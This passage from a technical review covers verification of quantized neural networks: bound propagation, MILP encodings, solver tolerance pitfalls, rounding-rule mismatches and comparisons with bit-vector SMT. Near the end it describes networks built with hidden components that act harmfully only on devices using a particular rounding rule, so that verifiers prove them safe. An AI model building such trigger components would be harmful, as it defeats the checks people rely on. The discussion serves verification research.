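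With very few bits, subtracting separate intervals can give tighter bounds than the linear version. On an ACAS Xu network quantized to 4 bits, separate intervals at radius 3 gave an average width of 0.70 and proved 15 of 25 claims, while the linear version gave a width of 145.7 and proved none. At 10 bits, the widths were 3.67 for separate intervals and 0.01 for the linear version, which proved all 25 claims. In the 4-bit format, half a rounding unit is 0.125 in real terms, and six hidden layers amplify it repeatedly. Clipping limits this growth for separate intervals because no hidden value can exceed 3.75.

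Debbas and colleagues compared their zonotopes with QEBVerif's linear version on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, all around the same input point. They compared the average widths of the bounds on the output difference.

| Radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
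| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took 2 milliseconds on average, constrained ones 382 and QEBVerif's analysis 564. The advantage at small radii comes mainly from networks with few bits. At radius 6, the constrained zonotope's width was 5.1 against 34.3 for 6-bit networks, but 3.7 against 2.8 for 10-bit networks. From radius 13 on, no method gives a useful bound on average. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove error bounds of 0.4 or less on this benchmark.

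The zonotope method handles rounding better, but it processes the two networks separately and subtracts only at the end. This shows at radius 19, where its widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6-bit and 10-bit quantization, so they depended almost entirely on the size of the input region. Letting both networks share the noise symbols of their inputs made almost no difference on average, which suggests that the symbols added at each neuron cause most of the width. Debbas and colleagues mention 2025 work by Teuber and colleagues that uses zonotopes to track the relationship between two networks. Combining that idea with the joint treatment of rounding and clipping might keep the advantages of both methods.

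### What bounds do for the integer program

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of interval analysis on QVIP using a 6-bit MNIST network with 64 hidden neurons. They combined 100 correctly classified images with seven radii from 1 to 30, encoded each of the 700 problems with and without interval analysis, and limited each of the 1,400 tasks to two hours. They report that interval analysis removed a large share of the Booleans and constraint terms and substantially reduced verification time. The reduction was smaller at larger radii, as in the toy network, but those problems were often easy anyway because a large region usually contains a counterexample that the solver finds quickly. None of the images was robust at radius 30.

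QVIP should benefit from intervals more than other encodings, because it has a Boolean for every possible output value. EQV has only a few 0-1 variables per neuron, and the bounds help mainly by fixing those of neurons that never reach a limit and narrowing the ranges of the remaining variables. Huang and colleagues ran EQV's integer program alone, then with the bounds from Marabou, then with the gradient search described below. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST images were still unresolved after 300 seconds with each version.

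| Network | Radius | ILP alone | With bounds | With bounds and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4 filters | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional, 4 filters | 16 | 46 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 12 | 31 | 36 | 17 |
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 16 | 57 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 hidden layers of 256 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| 2 hidden layers of 512 | 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
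| 2 hidden layers of 512 | 12 | 100 | 99 | 92 |

With bounds, EQV solved the problems for all 100 images on the convolutional network at radius 4 in 222 seconds. Without bounds, these problems were nearly intractable. The network's structure probably helps. A convolutional neuron has far fewer inputs than a dense one, so a small change to every pixel moves its weighted sum much less. More neurons then stay on one side of their clipping limits and need no 0-1 variables.

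Bounds did not always help. For the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, they made solving the integer program more than three times as fast at radius 4, but at radius 12 the number of timeouts rose from 31 to 36. Huang and colleagues attribute such cases to the overhead of computing the bounds, but that overhead seems too small to explain the slowdown here. At radius 4, computing the bounds and solving the problem together took less than a second per image, while at radius 12 the version with bounds took 28 seconds more per image than the version without. A more likely cause is that changed bounds lead the solver to branch differently, sometimes for the worse. The difference of five images in 100 may also mean little, because small changes can affect solving times unpredictably.

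At radius 12 and above, the bounds for the larger dense networks are so wide that they barely affect the number of timeouts. Most of the remaining improvement comes from finding counterexamples without the solver.

### Gradient search through rounding

Attacks on ordinary networks use gradients to calculate how the outputs respond to small changes in each input, then move the input in the direction that most favours a wrong class. This fails in a quantized network because rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. By the chain rule, so is the derivative of the whole network.

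Huang and colleagues build a floating-point copy of the network that performs the rounding but ignores it when calculating derivatives. They replace each rounding step by

y = Round(x) + x − detach(x),

where detach(x) has the same value as x but counts as a constant in the derivative. The last two terms cancel, so y is the rounded value, while the derivative is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Removing the rounding altogether would also give a derivative of 1, but later layers would then receive slightly wrong values. Their derivatives depend on those values, since a neuron just below a clipping limit has a slope of 1 and one just above it has a slope of 0, and the errors would build up from layer to layer.

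With the copy in place, a standard attack applies. EQV uses a method similar to projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. For the toy network at (10, 2), the derivatives of y₂ − y₁ are

(9 + 2·24)/256 = 57/256 for x₁ and (−20 + 2·17)/256 = 14/256 for x₂.

Both are positive, so the attack lowers both inputs. If the radius is 8, it moves towards the corner (2, 0), the counterexample from the first section. The numbers 57 and 14 also appeared in the linear bound on the gap. The attack uses the same linear expression as the bound, but to find the input where it is smallest, while the bound is used to show that the expression is large enough even there.

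At radius 4 the attack ends at (6, 0), where the outputs are 5 and 6, without finding a counterexample, and the linear bound proves that none exists. At radii 6 and 7 there is also no counterexample, but the bound is too weak to prove it, so neither method can settle the question and the integer program is needed. Huang and colleagues observed the same pattern on a network with 100 hidden neurons. Bound propagation alone settled many images at small radii and tightened the integer program at intermediate ones. At large radii it became ineffective, and the search was more useful. Adding the search at radius 16 reduced the timeouts for this network from 60 to 15.

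### Training networks that bounds can verify

Gradients can also pass through the bounds. Interval bound propagation, a training method for real-valued networks, computes output intervals for a region around each training example and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those intervals. For the toy network at radius 4, that worst case is y₂ = 4 against y₁ = 14. Ordinary training would use only the outputs for the central input, 8 and 10, which give no reason to change the weights.

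Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea to integer arithmetic in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. Their algorithm computes the gradient of an abstract version of the quantized network, which processes sets of inputs instead of single ones. They reported that it clearly outperformed earlier methods for training and certifying robust quantized networks. The toy network is robust at radius 1, but interval analysis cannot prove it. Training of this kind favours weights for which the fast interval calculation is enough to prove robustness.

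## Whether the solver's answer is exact

A proof of robustness requires the encoding to describe the arithmetic exactly, the solver to decide the constraints correctly, and the device to run the arithmetic that the encoding describes. The derivations so far address only the first requirement. The tools of Mistry, Zhang and Huang and their colleagues all use Gurobi, which computes in floating point and accepts small constraint violations. A device may also round differently from the encoding.

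### What Gurobi accepts as a solution

By default, Gurobi accepts a constraint that is violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable as an integer if its value is within 10⁻⁵ of an integer, according to its manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. Both tolerances are absolute, so they don't change with the size of the numbers in a constraint. Users can lower either one to 10⁻⁹ but no further, according to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*. CPLEX has the same default tolerance for integers, and round-off can leave small deviations even if the user sets it to zero, according to IBM's *integrality tolerance*.

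Because of its tolerances, Gurobi can report a model with contradictory constraints as feasible. For example, the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ contradict each other, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance. Whether Gurobi reports such a model as feasible or infeasible depends on the algorithm and on the simplifications it makes before the search. Gurobi does not search for solutions that satisfy the constraints only within the tolerance, but it accepts any it finds.

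Because tolerances can only add solutions, they can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs, provided the solver's other calculations are accurate. An encoding avoids both if every true solution satisfies the constraints and every false one violates some constraint by clearly more than the tolerance. This margin depends on three constants that the encodings do not fully specify, namely the offset used for rounding down, the ε that replaces strict inequalities, and M.

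### A large M can change a neuron's output

Gurobi illustrates the effect of M with the constraint x ≤ M·y, where M = 10⁶ and y is 0 or 1. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as zero, so x can be 9.999 when it should be 0. With M = 10³, x could only reach 0.01.

In the toy network, this error is large enough to produce a counterexample without changing the input. The original input (10, 2) gives outputs 8 and 10. Suppose the encoding clips the first output with the big-M maximum, which includes the constraint z ≤ x + M·δ₂. Here x = 8 and δ₂ should be 0, but with M = 10⁶ and δ₂ = 0.000009, z can be 17, so the first class appears to win.

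The solver needs a small M, but the encoding papers recommend a large one without giving a value. Mistry and colleagues describe M as large enough to count as infinite, Zhang and colleagues call for an "extremely large" number, and Huang and colleagues call for a very large one.

Because the neuron values are integers, a small error is harmless. An output that should be 0 can only become 1 if the slack reaches almost a whole unit, which requires M to be about 100,000. Setting M from the neuron's own bounds, which also tightens the relaxation, usually keeps it far below this. For example, at attack radius 4, the pre-activation value of a first-layer neuron with 784 inputs, signed 8-bit weights of at most 127 in absolute value and a division by 128 can vary by at most 6,223 units. If this range includes zero, neither bound is more than 6,223 from zero, so the slack is at most 0.06.

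### The offset for rounding down

To round a quotient p down to an integer n, Mistry and colleagues require

p − offset ≤ n ≤ p.

If the division is a right shift by F places, p is a multiple of 2^−F, and every offset from 1 − 2^−F up to but not including 1 is mathematically exact. They recommend 1 − 2^−2B for B-bit numbers, which works for every shift in the network. They consider precision problems unlikely because a floating-point variable can store this constant, but the solver's tolerance is still a problem.

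Suppose p is exactly 15. The constraints should rule out n = 14, which would need an offset of 1, but the recommended offset is only 2^(−2B) less than 1. This margin is 1.5·10⁻⁵ at 8 bits and 9.5·10⁻⁷ at 10 bits. The 10-bit margin is smaller than the feasibility tolerance, so the solver may accept n = 14. Since n may also differ from an integer by 10⁻⁵, the margin is already too small at 9 bits.

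Even at 8 bits the protection is weak, because the inputs to the sum are also variables with a tolerance. If one input with a weight of 24 is too low by 10⁻⁵ and the shift is four places, the quotient falls by 1.5·10⁻⁵, which together with the feasibility tolerance uses up the margin.

Choosing the midpoint of the permitted range for the actual shift gives much more room. With u = 2^−(F+1), half the spacing between possible quotients, the offset is 1 − u. The upper limit can move by the same amount:

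p − 1 + u ≤ n ≤ p + u.

Now the correct n satisfies both inequalities with at least u to spare, and every other integer violates one of them by at least u.

| Word size | Shift | Margin with recommended offset | Margin with midpoint offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 4 | 2.4·10⁻⁴ | 0.031 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 1.5·10⁻⁵ | 0.031 |
| 10 bits | 6 | 9.5·10⁻⁷ | 0.0078 |
| 16 bits | 8 | 2.3·10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0020 |

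The midpoint margin corresponds to half a unit of the weighted sum before the shift. Input errors of 10⁻⁵ each can reach this margin only if the absolute values of the neuron's weights add up to at least about 50,000. With 784 inputs, the average absolute weight would have to be at least about 64, half the 8-bit maximum.

The midpoint offset must match each layer's shift, because an offset that is too large can cause a false alarm and one that is too small can cause a false proof. For example, if an encoder used 0.96875, the offset for a four-place shift, in a layer that shifts by eight places, no integer n would satisfy the constraints for seven of the 256 possible remainders. If the remainders were evenly distributed and independent, a layer of 100 neurons would lose about 94% of its inputs, and the solver could report a false proof if all the counterexamples were among the lost inputs.

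### The ε for strict inequalities

QVIP's constraints include the strict inequality p < aᵢ at the upper end of each step. Zhang and colleagues implement it as p + ε ≤ aᵢ and allow any ε smaller than the precision of the expression. In the toy network, ε can be any value between 0 and 1/16.

The choice of ε matters when a pre-activation value is halfway between two integers. For the input (3, 0), the pre-activation value of h₂ is 72/16 = 4.5, which QVIP rounds up to 5. The outputs are then 3 and 4, and the second class wins. If ε is 10⁻⁶ or less, the solver may accept h₂ = 4 instead. Both outputs are then 3, the tie goes to the first class, and the solver reports a counterexample at radius 7, although the encoded network is robust at that radius. With ε = 1/32, h₂ = 4 violates the constraint by 1/32, so the solver rejects it.

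Choosing ε is harder in EQV because the rescaling factor can be any real number. Huang and colleagues write that a proper ε can be found from this factor, since the sum it multiplies is an integer. However, an ε smaller than the spacing between possible values of p can still be too large. Suppose the factor is 0.0037 and the zero points and bias are 0. A sum of 2,027 gives p = 7.4999, which should round to 7. With ε = 0.001, well below the spacing of 0.0037, the constraints require p − r ≤ 0.499 and r − p ≤ 0.5. Neither 7 nor 8 satisfies both, so the model excludes this input. For this factor, ε must not exceed 0.0001.

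Factors with more digits leave even less room for ε. About 69,000 different sums produce outputs between 0 and 255, and the closest to a tie is typically only about 10⁻⁵ away. No ε can then separate rounding up from rounding down by more than the solver's tolerance. The safest choice is ε = 0, which allows both neighbouring integers at a tie. This never excludes a real input, so it cannot cause a false proof, but the solver may return false counterexamples.

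### Replaying a counterexample

A verifier can easily detect a false counterexample by rounding the solver's input values to integers, checking that they lie in the allowed region, and running the network on them. If the class does not change, the counterexample is false and the question is still open. The verifier can then exclude that input and continue, tighten the constants, or return "unknown".

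Gurobi also has a setting, IntegralityFocus, that makes such cases rarer. When it is on, the solver tries to find solutions that remain nearly feasible after all integer variables are rounded to whole numbers. The setting slows the search slightly and does not always work, so replay is still necessary.

The verifier can check an "unsafe" answer by running the network on the counterexample, but it can't check a proof of safety this way because the proof covers every input in the region.

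Solvers do sometimes report that a feasible problem is infeasible, and in a verifier this error would appear as a proof of robustness. Gurobi demonstrates the error on a linear program with 975 constraints that normally takes its solver 0.03 seconds. A script multiplies the columns by random factors, which changes the units of the variables but leaves the problem mathematically the same. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still finds the right optimum but warns of a large constraint violation. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stops almost at once and reports that the model is infeasible or unbounded.

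Gurobi may also falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the feasibility tolerance or the integrality tolerance is too low, according to AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility* and *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, respectively. Lowering both to 10⁻⁹ reduces false counterexamples, which replay would catch anyway, but may therefore increase the risk of false proofs, which replay would not catch. Wider margins in the encoding do not have this disadvantage. Gurobi recommends keeping all coefficients within a range of six orders of magnitude, which a huge M makes impossible.

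An attacker could also provoke such errors on purpose. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites 2021 work by Zombori and colleagues that misleads a verifier by exploiting the numerical weaknesses of a MILP solver. That work used real-valued networks. Small integer weights probably make such attacks harder to construct, but the rescaling factors and M can still differ by many orders of magnitude.

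### Proofs that another program can check

A linear program's infeasibility has a short certificate. One multiplies each constraint by a suitable nonnegative number and adds the results so that all variables cancel and a false statement about numbers remains. For the toy network at radius 4, five constraints are enough:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| y₁ − (12h₁ + 5h₂)/16 ≤ 1/2 | 1 |
| (13h₁ + 7h₂)/16 − y₂ ≤ 1/2 | 1 |
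| y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −h₁ ≤ 0 | 1/16 |
| −h₂ ≤ −9 | 1/8 |

The first two lines come from rounding, the third is the negated property, and the last two are the neurons' lower bounds. The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −1/8, which gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/8. Anyone can check this with fractions, without trusting Gurobi. If every constraint were violated by 10⁻⁶, the right side would rise by only 3.2·10⁻⁶, far too little to remove the contradiction.

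The multipliers do not have to be exact. If a solver returned 0.0625001 instead of 1/16, the left side would have a remainder of −10⁻⁷·h₁. Since h₁ is at most 63, this remainder is never below −6.3·10⁻⁶, and the contradiction still holds. A checker can therefore take the solver's floating-point multipliers, add everything up in exact arithmetic and use the variables' bounds to bound the terms that do not cancel.

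Gurobi can return such multipliers, but only for linear programs. A proof that required branching needs one certificate for each branch where the search stopped, and a check that the branches cover every integer solution. Any additional inequalities the solver derived need justification too. A verifier could obtain the certificates by recording its own branching decisions and solving the linear program at the end of each branch. Exact solvers do this internally. The 2025 release of SCIP, an open-source solver, added a mode that solves MILPs with rational numbers and can write a certificate for a separate checker. Exact arithmetic is slower, so a practical verifier might search with Gurobi and use the exact solver only to confirm proofs.

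Certificates do not cover bounds that the verifier computed beforehand. If an upper bound on p is exactly 7.5 but floating-point arithmetic returns 7.4999999, the encoder will remove 8 from the neuron's possible outputs. Fixed-point networks avoid this problem because the verifier can compute their intervals entirely in integers. For real scales, it has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

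### A different tie rule can invalidate the proof

Even a certified proof applies only to the encoded arithmetic. QVIP and EQV round ties up, whereas the encoding by Mistry and colleagues always rounds down. PyTorch's rounding function rounds ties to the nearest even integer, the default in the IEEE floating-point standard, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4.

The toy network shows the consequences at the input (3, 0), which is at distance 7 from (10, 2):

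| Rounding rule | Hidden values | Outputs before rounding | Stored outputs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest, ties up | 2, 5 | 3.0625, 3.8125 | 3, 4 | Second |
| To nearest, ties to even | 2, 4 | 2.75, 3.375 | 3, 3 | First |
| Always down | 1, 4 | 2.0, 2.5625 | 2, 2 | First |

The maximum robustness radius falls from 7 to 6 under either of the other rounding rules. QVIP's proof at radius 7 holds for the arithmetic it encodes but not for a device that rounds ties to even.

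Exact rounding ties are common in fixed-point networks. After a right shift by four bits, one of the 16 possible remainders is a tie. Ties are rare with arbitrary real scales, but this offers little protection because a verifier searches for inputs that violate the property being checked.

With ε = 0, the constraints allow either neighbour at every tie, so a proof holds for every device that rounds to the nearest integer, whatever its tie rule. However, the encoding is less precise. In the toy network, it proves robustness up to radius 5. At radius 6, the solver can return (4, 2), where the outputs before rounding are 2.5 and 3.5, and round both to 3. This counterexample fails on replay under both tie rules, so the verifier has to continue the search.

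### EQV and PyTorch's arithmetic

Huang and colleagues describe EQV as the first formal approach that "precisely captures" the quantization scheme of PyTorch and TensorFlow. EQV models the scales and zero points, but the claim is too strong for individual operations, partly because of how ties are rounded. On ordinary Intel and AMD processors, PyTorch's quantized layers round ties to even, so the order of operations matters. EQV adds the zero point before rounding, which would make no difference if ties were rounded up but can change the result if they are rounded to even and the zero point is odd. For example, with a zero point of 1, rounding 2.5 and then adding 1 gives 3, while adding 1 first and then rounding 3.5 gives 4.

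To rescale the integer sum, EQV multiplies it by an exact real factor, whereas PyTorch on these processors first converts it to a 32-bit floating-point number. This format cannot represent every integer above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), and a neuron with 784 eight-bit inputs can reach a sum of about 25.4 million. PyTorch also rounds the product to the nearest floating-point number, and near 200 these numbers are 1.5·10⁻⁵ apart. A value just below a tie can therefore be rounded up to the tie. Widening the rounding band slightly would cover these cases.

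TensorFlow Lite's reference code avoids floating-point arithmetic in this step by multiplying the sum by a 32-bit integer and shifting the result right. Depending on how the code is compiled, it may round after each operation instead of only at the end. Suppose the multiplication gives 119.6 and the shift divides by 16. The exact quotient is 7.475, which rounds to 7, but rounding first gives 120, then 7.5, which rounds to 8. For a shift by n places, letting the output differ from the exact quotient p by up to 0.5 + 2^−(n+1) covers both ways of rounding. An exact encoding would be harder for Gurobi. The multiplier is above a billion, far outside the recommended range. Its product with a 25-bit sum can also need 56 bits, and a double-precision number holds only 53.

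EQV's formula adds the bias after rescaling, in units of the output. Integer implementations usually add it to the sum before rescaling, in much finer units. With a rescaling factor of 0.0037, a bias of 135 in those finer units equals 0.4995 output units. The formula is correct if the encoder keeps this fraction, but rounding the bias to a whole output unit puts the pre-activation value off by almost half a unit.

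These differences affect few inputs, and EQV may still agree with PyTorch on almost every image. A direct test would fix the model's inputs to a real image, have the solver compute the values of all the neurons, and compare them with the integers that PyTorch stores. Random images would quickly reveal a wrong bias or zero point, but the test should also include sums chosen to produce ties.

### Overflow in the accumulator

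All three encodings assume that the accumulator, the register that holds the weighted sum, never overflows. With signed 8-bit weights and unsigned 8-bit inputs, each product is at most 32,640 in absolute value. A 32-bit accumulator can therefore add at least 65,793 products without overflowing, far more than any neuron in these experiments needs.

A 16-bit accumulator can overflow after adding two products of 8-bit numbers. Some Intel processors multiply 8-bit numbers with an instruction that adds pairs of products in 16 bits and clips the result if it overflows. To prevent this, PyTorch has a setting that limits layer inputs to seven bits. The sum of two products is then at most 32,512 in absolute value, which fits in 16 bits. Without this setting, the device may compute a clipped sum, which none of the encodings describes.

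A complete description of the arithmetic must also specify when rounding happens. Alsmann and colleagues define a fixed-point arithmetic by its word size, fractional bits, rounding mode and overflow mode, and apply both modes after every operation. Quantized devices usually round only once, after summing all the products. For h₁ at the input (10, 2), the products divided by 16 are 5.625 and −2.5. Rounding each of them first, with ties up, gives 6 − 2 = 4, whereas the device adds them to get 3.125 and then rounds to 3.

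### Verified networks that fail once deployed

The model can also differ from the device for real-valued networks, where the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, with rounding towards minus infinity, this is 0 if evaluated from left to right but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order each time.

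"No Soundness in the Real World" distinguishes *theoretical soundness*, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact real-valued output, from *practical soundness*, where they contain whatever the deployed network computes. It proves that the first does not imply the second. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it would still verify the theoretical network rather than the deployed one. The paper also constructs networks with hidden components that detect the precision or order of operations and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable to these networks.

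Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative that could allow practically sound verification. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the register clips after every addition. In eight bits, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when evaluated from left to right, because the first sum clips to 127, but 100 when the subtraction comes first.

The same kind of attack could exploit a quantized network's rounding rule. A neuron with weights of 0 and a bias worth half an output unit stores 1 if the device rounds ties up and 0 if it rounds them to even. An attacker could use this neuron to activate a harmful part of the network only on devices that use one of these rules. A verifier that encodes the other rule would give the neuron the wrong constant value and prove that the harmful part never runs.

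### Bit-vector solving

A bit-vector formula represents machine words directly, so it needs no M, offset or ε, and its solver has no numerical tolerance. Rounding down is a shift, and rounding ties to even only requires checking the lowest bits. Bit-vector addition normally wraps around on overflow. TensorFlow Lite's rescaling becomes a 64-bit multiplication followed by shifts, which would be numerically difficult for Gurobi. Once the formula is translated to propositional logic, many SAT solvers can also record a proof for an independent checker.

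Gurobi stores every variable as a double-precision number regardless of the network's word size. Mistry and colleagues say this is why their running times hardly grow with the number of bits. The same property explains why the margin of their recommended offset shrinks with every added bit while the solver's tolerance stays the same.

Bit-vector solving removes the risk of numerical error, but the formula must still match the device's arithmetic. If the formula rounded ties up, the solver would also prove the toy network robust at radius 7, and that proof would be wrong for a device that rounds ties to even.

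## Speed and coverage against bit-vector SMT

Bit-vector solvers avoid Gurobi's numerical tolerances, but in comparisons from 2022 they usually solved fewer cases than integer programming and took longer. The exception was a benchmark of aircraft controllers, on which integer programming timed out more often.

### How a bit-vector solver treats a layer

A bit-vector formula follows the device's steps. Multiplications and additions are operations on machine words, and a right shift drops the lowest bits. Clipping is a nested if-then-else that outputs 0 if the value is negative, 63 if it exceeds 63, and the value itself otherwise. The solver converts each operation into a circuit of logic gates (bit-blasting). A SAT solver then searches for bits that satisfy the whole circuit and the negated property.

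The circuits grow quickly because the words must be wide enough to hold every intermediate result. The product of two k-bit numbers needs 2k bits, and a sum of n such products needs about log₂ n more, plus one for the sign. For a neuron with 784 six-bit inputs and six-bit weights, the total is 23 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues found that leaving out the lowest bit of every number halved the running time on average.

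*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* makes these formulas smaller in three ways:

- *Removing dead branches.* Interval analysis shows which clipping limits a neuron can reach. In the toy network at radius 4, only h₁ can pass a limit, and only the lower one, so one of the eight comparisons remains.
- *Using fewer bits.* The same intervals show how wide each word must be. The weighted sum for h₁ lies between −66 and 126, which fits in 8 bits instead of 14.
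- *Sharing multiplications.* If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula can shift 3x left by one place instead of multiplying again.

The printed condition for removing both branches has the two bounds swapped. Applied literally, it would leave h₁ unclipped.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the improvements on a 6-bit MNIST network with the SMT solver Boolector, using 391 correctly classified images at radii 1 to 4. Boolector can use the SAT solvers Lingeling and CaDiCaL internally.

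| Version | Images settled |
|---|---|
| Earlier encoding, Lingeling | 63 |
| Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | 115 |
| All three improvements, CaDiCaL | 318 |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 |
| Without narrower words | 315 |
| Without dead-branch removal | 88 |
| Without interval analysis | 107 |

Nearly all of the gain came from removing dead branches. Boolector first tries a fast local search that may miss solutions, and turns to bit-blasting only if this fails. Henzinger and colleagues believe, though they did not test this, that the other two improvements simplify the circuits but make the local search less effective by linking more variables to each other.

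### QVIP against the improved encoding

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with this improved tool on four 6-bit networks, two of which came from Henzinger and colleagues. They used a 28-core Xeon machine, radii from 1 to 4 and a limit of two hours per task. The bit-vector tool can use only one thread, so they ran QVIP both with one thread and with 28. Converted from percentages, the numbers of settled tasks are:

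| Network | Tasks | Bit-vector | QVIP, 1 thread | QVIP, 28 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 hidden neurons | 391 | 315 | 391 | 391 |
| MNIST, 100 hidden neurons | 393 | 108 | 366 | 375 |
| MNIST, hidden layers of 64 and 32 | 196 | 24 | 122 | 133 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 hidden neurons | 264 | 193 | 263 | 263 |

The difference was greatest at the larger radii. At radius 4, QVIP settled all tasks on the 64-neuron MNIST network, while the bit-vector tool settled 54.6%. On the 100-neuron network, QVIP settled 80.8% with one thread and the bit-vector tool settled none. QVIP missed only one Fashion-MNIST task, which neither tool had settled after 24 hours.

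QVIP was also much faster on the tasks that the bit-vector tool could settle. For each network and radius, its total single-threaded time was 24 to about 3,900 times shorter. The exact factor means little because a few slow tasks dominate each total. For example, in Henzinger and colleagues' own MNIST tests, the median time was 5 seconds and the mean was 90 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have run the older tool properly. On the 64-neuron MNIST network, it settled 99, 93, 70 and 53 images at the four radii, compared with 99, 94, 71 and 54 in the original experiments, which allowed more than two hours per task. Only Henzinger and colleagues mention a second hidden layer of 32 neurons in this network, but the nearly identical results suggest that both groups tested the same network and that one description is wrong.

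### The MILP encoding against two bit-vector tools

Mistry and colleagues mainly compared their encoding with an older bit-vector tool, which translates a general theory of fixed-point arithmetic and lacks the three improvements above. They used eight-bit numbers throughout and a four-core desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Benchmark | MILP, 1 thread | MILP, 8 threads | Bit-vector |
|---|---|---|---|
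| MNIST, 315 problems | 290 settled | 315 settled | None settled |
| Collision Avoidance, 500 problems | 10 times faster | 15 times faster | |
| TwinStream, 81 problems | 2.26 times faster, 15 timeouts | 2.5 times faster, 15 timeouts | 17 timeouts |
| ACAS Xu, 180 problems | 2.5 times faster, 40 timeouts | 13 times faster, 20 timeouts | 5 timeouts |

The MNIST problems involved four networks, the largest with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The time limit was one minute for the smallest network and one hour for the others. Boolector timed out on every problem for three of the networks and ran out of memory on the fourth. The memory failures may be partly due to the setup, because Mistry and colleagues ran eight single-threaded experiments at a time, which would leave each with about 2 GB.

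The advantage of integer linear programming over bit-vector SMT is much smaller on the TwinStream networks. Each network computes the difference between two identical halves and adds a positive constant, so its output is positive by construction. This was hard to prove with either method on the harder networks.

A second comparison used the improved bit-vector tool, 6-bit numbers, one thread and a 180-second time limit. Mistry and colleagues report that the MILP encoding was 15 times faster on MNIST and 8.5 times faster on Fashion-MNIST. The MILP encoding resolved all 800 cases, while the bit-vector tool timed out on 288.

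The figure of 288 timeouts is probably too high. If 288 of the 800 cases timed out, the bit-vector tool settled 512, which is exactly the total in Henzinger and colleagues' published tables. But Henzinger and colleagues tested only 655 images, because they left out misclassified ones and used fewer Fashion-MNIST images at radii 3 and 4. Mistry and colleagues therefore seem to have taken the published results and counted the 145 untested images as timeouts. The tool failed on 143 of the 655 images tested, or 22%.

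The speed factors may have the same origin. If the factor of 15 comes from the published mean of 90 seconds, the MILP took about 6 seconds per image, slightly longer than the bit-vector tool's median of 5. The two methods would then be about equally fast on a typical image, and the MILP's advantage would come from difficult images. Mistry and colleagues describe the two setups as slightly different but comparable.

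### Where the bit-vector solver did better

On ACAS Xu, the MILP solver was faster on average than the bit-vector solver when it finished, but it timed out eight times as often with one thread and four times as often with eight. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and four properties that describe which advice the system must not give in certain situations.

Mistry and colleagues suggest that the single-threaded solver got stuck in the wrong part of the search space. To test this, they ran several copies of Gurobi at once on eight threads, with slightly different settings so that each explored the problem differently. The timeouts fell from 40 to 20, which they take as confirmation. The result fits their explanation, but eight threads also do more work than one within the time limit, and the test did not separate the two effects. They write that they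 are looking for other causes of the remaining 20 timeouts.

The small number of inputs may be one such cause. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, normally scaled to a range about one unit wide. With four fractional bits, each input can take about 17 values, which gives at most 1.4 million combinations. A program could run the network on all of them in minutes. A SAT solver can benefit too, because fixing the few input bits determines all the other bits. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, which is too many to fix one by one.

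The properties also cover large parts of the input space rather than small changes to one image, so the LP relaxation is probably loose. Mistry and colleagues did not test either effect. One could test them by narrowing the input ranges step by step and recording when each solver begins to fail.

### Why integer programming was usually faster

QVIP was faster than bit-vector SMT in practice, even though it has a Boolean for each flat step produced by rounding and clipping. Henzinger and colleagues had argued that the number of these steps is exponential in the number of bits, which would make methods based on linear programming "extremely inefficient". This concern does not apply to an encoding that rounds with two inequalities, because it does not list the steps.

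Zhang and colleagues suspect that the number of bits and the many if-then-else operations slow down the SMT solver, whereas QVIP represents each neuron's value as an integer and replaces the if-then-else operations with Booleans. They did not test this, but the earlier experiments give it some support, since removing dead branches raised the number of settled images from 88 to 318. Their explanation cannot be complete, because QVIP's Booleans also represent choices between cases.

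The treatment of weighted sums probably matters as well. A linear solver treats a weighted sum as a single constraint that it can add to others. For the toy network at radius 4, adding five constraints with suitable multipliers proves robustness. After bit-blasting, a SAT solver no longer has these constraints and must reach the same conclusion through individual gates and carry bits. For some simple counting arguments, such as showing that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are ten holes, the standard reasoning of SAT solvers needs proofs that grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, while adding inequalities gives a short proof.

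This would also explain why the number of bits affects the two methods differently. In a scalability test that Mistry and colleagues report with their MNIST results, the older bit-vector tool timed out on every problem with numbers longer than four bits, while the MILP's running time stayed fairly stable. More bits add gates to every circuit, but in the MILP they only widen the ranges of the variables.

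### How fair the comparisons were

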